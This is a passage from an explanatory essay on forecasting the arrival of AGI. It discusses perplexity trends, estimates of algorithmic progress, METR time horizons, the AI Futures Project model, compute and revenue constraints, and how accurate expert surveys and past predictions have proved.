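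OpenAI measured how well its models predicted some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody could have worked out from the scaling law that 47% would be enough to solve open problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but gives no formula for what they will be.

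How soon the score reaches that range depends on which part of the trend you extend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this. He also mentions that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

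Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who also helped discover the early scaling laws, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but thought it inadequate as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of general capability:

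| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to answer directly. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as calling this possibly "a more dangerous path". Each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare scores between companies.

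Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a forecaster misses by tracking only loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, general ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the ability of the best of these models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half the progress came from something other than pretraining. That share may be different for the leading companies' private models.

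Loss was a poor guide to the pace of progress in both parts of OpenAI's record. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable. In 2026 it fell much faster, but two broad indices of ability stayed on their existing trends. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

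*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds a mathematical objection. It proves that if a language model of the usual design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite having very low perplexity on it. This matters less for forecasting than Kaplan's examples do, because the proof doesn't show that such sequences are common.

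### Is algorithmic progress 3-fold or 60-fold a year?

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The usual figure, Epoch AI's 3-fold a year, counts only gains in pretraining and covers models from 2012 to 2023. The analysis that MIRI published covers models from 2023 to 2025 and gives a rate of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results.

For each score on a broad test of ability, that analysis picks out the models that reached the score with less training compute than any model before them, and measures how fast the compute needed fell. This is called "catch-up" progress because it describes how little compute later developers need to match what someone has already done. It includes gains from reinforcement learning and from distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a large one. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce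 an existing ability, but the large model has to come first, so it doesn't advance the best models in the same way.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues for a much lower figure. It credits improvements in the core learning algorithm with less than a 10-fold gain in total, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer, the network design nearly all language models have used since about 2018. The author has never trained a language model and wrote the essay quickly, but it makes good use of a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues about what accounts for the 3-fold figure.

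Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain comes from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the move to Transformers and the better balance of model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues discovered. Suppose a Transformer is 5 times as efficient as the older design in a small training run and 50 times as efficient in a very large one. If researchers switch to Transformers in small runs and then only scale up to very large ones, the measured advantage grows 10-fold. The usual method would count this growth as years of steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved the algorithm since the switch.

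Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold a year. This may count some gains twice, according to the essay. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If engineers then get it back to 60%, a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% should not count this as a further 1.5-fold gain.

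The choice of figure has a large effect on the date. In the example from the discussion of Biological Anchors, AGI needs 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year from 10<sup>23</sup>. The different estimates then give these years:

| Algorithmic progress per year | What it measures | AGI in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Core learning algorithm, after the Transformer | 2038 |
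| 3-fold | Pretraining compute for fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2032 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess, including more efficient use of hardware | 2030 |
| 16-fold | Catch-up, including reinforcement learning, 2023–2025 | 2027 |
| 60-fold | The same, averaged differently | 2025 |

The forecast in the bottom row has already proved wrong. A catch-up rate is the wrong number for this calculation, though the failed forecast doesn't prove that catch-up progress is slower than 60-fold, since the 10<sup>35</sup> was only an assumption. A rate near 3-fold seems more reasonable for forecasting the best models, provided training runs keep growing. If they stopped growing, much of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too.

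### How METR measures time horizons

Because loss and compute say so little about ability, many forecasters prefer to extend a measure of ability itself. The most influential is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
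2. The AI attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running programs.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 0.85, the AI has a 24% chance on an 8-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 23 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

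A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the AI's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

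*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, on which the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for the newest models in that update, or roughly a tenfold increase in the horizon every year.

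This speed surprised Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had very few tasks that the model couldn't do. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

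To turn this trend into a date, suppose the milestone is a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching it from 12 hours in February 2026 takes 7.4 doublings. That gives a date of autumn 2028 if each doubling takes 131 days, and mid-2030 if each takes seven months. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 shifts the faster date by less than a year in either direction, to early 2029 if the starting point is 5.3 hours and to late 2027 if it is 66 hours. Setting the milestone at three working years instead of one adds only about seven months to the faster date.

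In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

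### Whose tasks?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, which most office work lacks. METR also times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task might take someone who already knows the program much less time. METR scores the tasks automatically, and it finds that AI does substantially worse when people judge whether the work as a whole is good enough to use.

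Estimates of AI time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software work that is easy and cheap to check and needs no new ideas. That put the 50% horizon for such work between a month and several years as of March 2026. These are tentative judgments by one researcher, who gave AI systems a few very large projects. In two of them, the AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research task that depended more on good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

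This is because an AI can write its own tests for such work and keep changing the program until it passes them. If the AI notices most of its mistakes, one wrong step no longer ruins the job, and the calculation about tasks with 100 steps doesn't apply. Horizons may then grow faster than exponentially, because each doubling is easier than the last. An AI that could always recover from its mistakes could complete tasks of this kind of any length.

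Horizons on real work inside companies seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extensions of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extended METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios affect the dates less than their size suggests. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take less than two years at four months each. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a forecaster would only have to add the delay. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. If that continues, adding two years won't be enough.

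Epoch AI also found that the rate of progress depends on the type of test. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of ability around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated on these conditions in recent reinforcement learning.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model combines several of these trends to predict the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that codes so well that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder is not yet an AGI, because it might still be bad at law or at choosing which research to do. In the model, it speeds up AI research, which leads to AI that also chooses research directions well, and eventually to AI that matches the best human experts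 at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The December 2025 version of the forecast extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. It adjusted the trend downward to allow for slower growth in compute, and upward because AI helps its own developers and because longer horizons may get easier to double. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind it, then entered their own values. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates moved partly because time horizons were doubling faster, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

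As that revision shows, the method has a problem because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Later in 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate the date. One extends the trend in AI companies' revenue until it reaches a level that the forecasters guess would go with an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown about 10-fold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of ability. The other, which they trust most, extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 2 means programmers with AI get as much done as twice as many programmers without it.

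In its simplest form, the speed-up method assumes that the excess of the speed-up over 1 grows exponentially. The excess is 0 when AI is no help at all. If the speed-up is *u* now, has to reach *U*, and the excess doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central values are a speed-up of 2 now, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that gives spring 2028. Changing one value at a time gives these results:

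| Change | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Speed-up now is 1.04 | 44 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2 | 33 |
| Speed-up now is 4 | 13 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32 | 25 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 |

The current speed-up and its doubling time matter most, and the evidence for both is weak. METR's experiments found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the excess over 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo raised the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was unusually strong for its date, and then to 5 months because researchers he respects expected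 slower growth.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to much better evidence and reported that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Programming is only one part of AI research, so this figure isn't directly comparable to Kokotajlo's starting value. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to check the doubling time.

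The assumption of exponential growth is also questionable. If AI does part of the programmers' work instantly and they do the rest, a speed-up of 2 means half of the original work remains, and a speed-up of 20 means only 5% does. The last few per cent is probably the work that is hardest for AI, such as deciding what a program should do. The full model accounts for this by slowing automation as it nears completion, but how much it slows is again a judgment.

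Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This should reassure readers less than it reassured him, because he chose the values for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The model's history is another reason for caution. The December 2025 version gave dates three to five years later than the previous version did, mainly because it modelled the automation of research differently. Within four months, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in response to new evidence.

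The group's latest update moved its dates only slightly earlier than mid-2028 and mid-2030. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, gave a 60% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had gotten 70% and nearly 90% from the model but thought those figures too confident. In December 2025 AI Futures Project reported a wider range for Lifland, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance only by 2085.

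For all the latest dates, forecasters assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or an agreement among companies to slow down. This is a big assumption, since Pachocki and Kaplan argued about how to set such limits, and OpenAI had already paused training of its top models in September 2026.

### Grading AI 2027

The group has also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research, and superintelligence soon follows. In 2026 the group averaged several measures and judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

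The scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, held up well. Its later sections did worse, as China had not merged its AI projects as predicted and one survey showed no increase in how much the public thought about AI. In Naam's harsher comparison, horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Both assessments can be accurate, because a quantity that doubles every four months grows 100-fold in just over two years. But a two-year delay would be a serious error in a scenario whose main events take place within three years.

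### Power, chips, money and data

Every date so far relies on trends that take more resources each year. The largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year, while the computing that Nvidia's chips provide per dollar and per joule grew about 1.26-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. To stay on trend without using lower-precision numbers or running for longer, companies have to increase spending and power 2.9-fold a year. If a training run now costs $1 billion and draws 100 megawatts, a run on this trend would cost $23 billion and draw 2.3 gigawatts in three years, and would cost $190 billion and draw 19 gigawatts in five.

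Three more years of this look feasible for the richest companies, but five look very difficult. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build, however much a customer is willing to pay. Funding also depends on sales. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' yearly revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than costs, which were growing 2.9-fold. If that trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, at the end of 2031, so revenue growth has to slow unless AI takes over most of the economy by then.

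A slowdown would delay AGI without stopping progress. If training runs grew 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress stayed at 3-fold, each tenfold increase in effective compute would take 18 months instead of one year. But if most algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, algorithmic progress would slow too. If it fell to 1.3-fold a year, each tenfold increase would take about three and a half years. A slowdown that began in 2029 would not affect forecasts of AGI by 2028, but a median forecast of 2035 depends on how likely a slowdown is.

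Growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning could slow for a similar reason. While reinforcement learning used a tiny share of a company's compute, the company could increase that share tenfold without buying more chips. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly once the share is large, because compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

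The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the effect of a text shortage. From Chinchilla's starting point, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 if engineers increase model size and data together. If they have no more data and use all the compute to increase model size, the loss falls by only 0.07, a little over half as much. Companies can partly replace human text with text from other models or with practice on problems that have checkable answers. Lifland thinks a data shortage would delay an Automated Coder only a little, but the forecasting model doesn't represent the shortage separately.

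### Work that is hard to check

More money cannot easily solve the remaining problem. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt, for example by testing a program or checking a proof. It is much harder to apply to much of law, management and science, where people may not know for years whether a decision, such as the choice of a research direction, was good.

METR's November tasks included some of this work. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Redwood Research found that models' judgment was improving considerably more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks, and called poor judgment the biggest obstacle to automating its own small research projects.

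There is some evidence on the other side. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, another organisation that tests AI, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which experiments to run. But those tasks had checkable answers, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to tasks without such answers.

This problem affects the date of AGI more than the date of an Automated Coder. Programmers can check much of their work easily, so coding may be almost fully automated while other professions still depend on human judgment. Redwood's researcher, after seeing AI do months of software work, still put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%.

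## What do experts expect, and how accurate have they been?

Redwood's figure of just under 30% is one person's judgment. Surveys collect judgments from hundreds or thousands of people, which reduces the effect of any one unusual answer but not of an error that most respondents share. AI researchers have been answering such surveys since 2016, and some of their forecasts can now be checked.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

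For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts, the project that compared the brain with supercomputers, wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues for AI research. Of these roughly 20,000 researchers, 2,778 took part, or about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers.

That is a normal response rate for so large a survey, but the other 85% might think differently. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by giving the topic only as "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and by paying people to respond. It also checked who hadn't replied and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to take part. Those who did take part expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a more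 representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

The survey had two questions about human-level AI: when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
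|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier, but it is 69 years later. Differences in what respondents knew can't explain this, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

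Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some people may also have included physical work only when they thought about occupations, or have given the date when employers would replace their staff, despite the instructions.

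A smaller change in wording also moved the date. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability of success within each. The 50% point for AI doing every task was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first version and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight.

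*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, but it would also reach 50% if half the respondents gave a 90% chance by then and the other half gave 10%, so the typical researcher may not think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

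Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind for AGI and worked one out from whatever the question suggested, so it is too strong to say that AI researchers expect AGI in 2047. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stays almost the same. The expected date for machines being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved by an average of one year.

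Respondents also misjudged which tasks would be hardest. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a famous open problem in 27, but AI managed the mathematics before the wiring.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle summarizes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

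Mathematics seems to have been an exception. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. (The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.) The estimate in the 2023 survey was 2050, so 14 months of progress had not brought the date any closer. The four-year difference may come from how the answers were combined, but either date was far too late, since the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium problems.

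### When will a panel agree that AGI exists?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

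This wave defined AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

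The Institute's own heading drops the "if" and describes 2050 as the median forecast. But the dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches one half in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.)

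The answer also depends on the panelists' opinion, which could lag behind the technology. Probably nobody will test an AI against the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation, so panelists would have to rely on impressions and partial evidence. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2045. Panelists could also agree too early if an impressive product persuaded them before it met the definition.

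In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both also run companies that profit from the idea that AGI has arrived.

Readers can easily mistake a forecast of future opinion for a forecast of events. The panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter objected that this misreported the answers, because the experts were predicting what panelists would later judge to have happened.

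The panel gave a later date than the 2023 AI Impacts survey for a milestone that is easier in most respects. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a person. The AI Impacts question allowed none of this, yet its respondents, who answered two and a half years before the panel, said 2047. The panel has different members, and its question also includes the time needed for agreement that AGI has arrived. We can't learn much about AGI from a difference of a few years between two surveys.

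### Three-quarters doubt scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates in a survey for its report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. There were 475 respondents, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% were from universities. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) states that 24 experienced researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and also drew on the views of the wider AI community.

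The 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. Someone who gave scaling a 40% chance of producing AGI could reasonably call it unlikely. Respondents who doubted scaling could still expect AGI soon by another route. TechSpot's headline, *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, goes further than the survey's findings, because a new method might also need more compute.

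It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. When the researchers answered, companies had only recently begun to use large amounts of reinforcement learning to make language models reason. A respondent who thought of scaling as bigger models and more text could have been right to doubt that it would lead to AGI, even if the newer training did. The mathematical results of 2026 came from models that combined this scaling with the newer training, so they don't settle whether the 76% were right, but they show that methods close to those of early 2025 could achieve much more than many researchers expected.

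### Scoring the forecasts

Todd, who had made forecasts of his own, went back in October 2026 to see how various groups had done over the previous 18 months. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
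| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

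Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd was more optimistic than most people on both tests in the table but still far too cautious. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and two were much too slow. For one of the three, AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, his median of $225 billion may turn out too high.

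Forecasts of time horizons can go out of date quickly. In the panel's April survey, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The same experts expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, or about six months at METR's recent rate and ten months at its older, slower one. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or they had not worked out what the trend implied.

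Todd's explanation of his own errors points to the second possibility. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast a rate midway between the old trend and the new one. He had also assumed that test scores rise by a fixed number of points, but early on they tend to multiply, so a rise from 5% to 10% tends to be followed by a rise to 20%, not 15%. For mathematics, he had expected a bigger gap between answering very hard questions and having new ideas.

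Company leaders' forecasts have been surprisingly accurate. Todd finds them only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that if leaders said something would happen in six months, you should have expected it in six to 18 months. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough in mathematics, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

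*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website by AI Forecast Ledger, reports a less flattering record. By September it had graded five well-known predictions, and only one had come true. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for being prominent are a poor sample, and the site counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd's rule allows for such delays, which is reasonable for judging roughly how fast AI is moving, but Musk's prediction fails under that rule too.

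Even *AI 2027*, which has mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred, underestimated revenue growth. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### From eighteen months to several decades

The scores are good evidence that most forecasters, including experts, underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming. They are weaker evidence about AGI than the number of misses suggests, because the misses are not independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's tasks and open problems in mathematics all involve work that a computer can check, which is where reinforcement learning helps most, so underestimating reinforcement learning could explain all of these misses. Revenue is a more independent measure, and it also grew faster than superforecasters expected. But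 most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The period also favoured optimists. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will seem to have good judgment after 18 months of it. To learn whether company leaders have better judgment or are just more optimistic, we would need to score them over a period when AI progressed more slowly than people expected. Superforecasters do seem to be learning from their mistakes. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their rating of the impact AI is likely to have by 2040. The increase was 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice the experts' increase.

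When AI improves faster than expected, how far forecasters should move their dates for AGI depends on what they think is missing. Suppose three forecasters in 2026 each expect AGI in 2050, then learn that AI is improving twice as fast as they had assumed. The first thought AGI needed only more of the same progress, so the 24-year wait halves and the date moves to 2038. The second had allowed 12 of the 24 years for a breakthrough that present methods won't supply, so only the other 12 years halve and the date moves to 2044. The third had allowed all 24 years for the breakthrough and has no reason to change the date.

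Test scores can't show which of the three is right. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such disputes rest largely on beliefs about history and technological change, and that expertise in AI gives no special authority on these. They cite the American historian Henry Adams, who early in the twentieth century extended the doubling rate of coal output to technology and human thought in general, and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

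The same question divides forecasters now. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Six months earlier, the median expert on the Institute's panel had forecast AGI for 2050. Some of that gap comes from the different milestones and the wait for agreement, but much of it comes from disagreement about whether AI that speeds up its own development will also learn to do work that is hard to check.

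## Does judging AI by human standards mislead forecasters?

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, so forecasters who underrate existing systems against that standard will probably predict too late a date for AGI, and those who overrate them too early a date.

Psychologists distinguish performance, or how well someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A student who cheats can do well without being competent, and a competent student can do badly because of nerves. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that AI researchers mostly apply this distinction in one direction, doubting that a language model's success shows real ability but accepting its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for holding machines to human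 standards without good reason, and they describe two forms of it.

### When the test causes the failure

The first form, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences like this, and people did better on the hardest ones. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples at the start of each prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

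The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, a much more prominent test. It is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. At its launch every leading model scored under 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. The scoring penalizes wasted moves so heavily that a model taking 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets only 1%.

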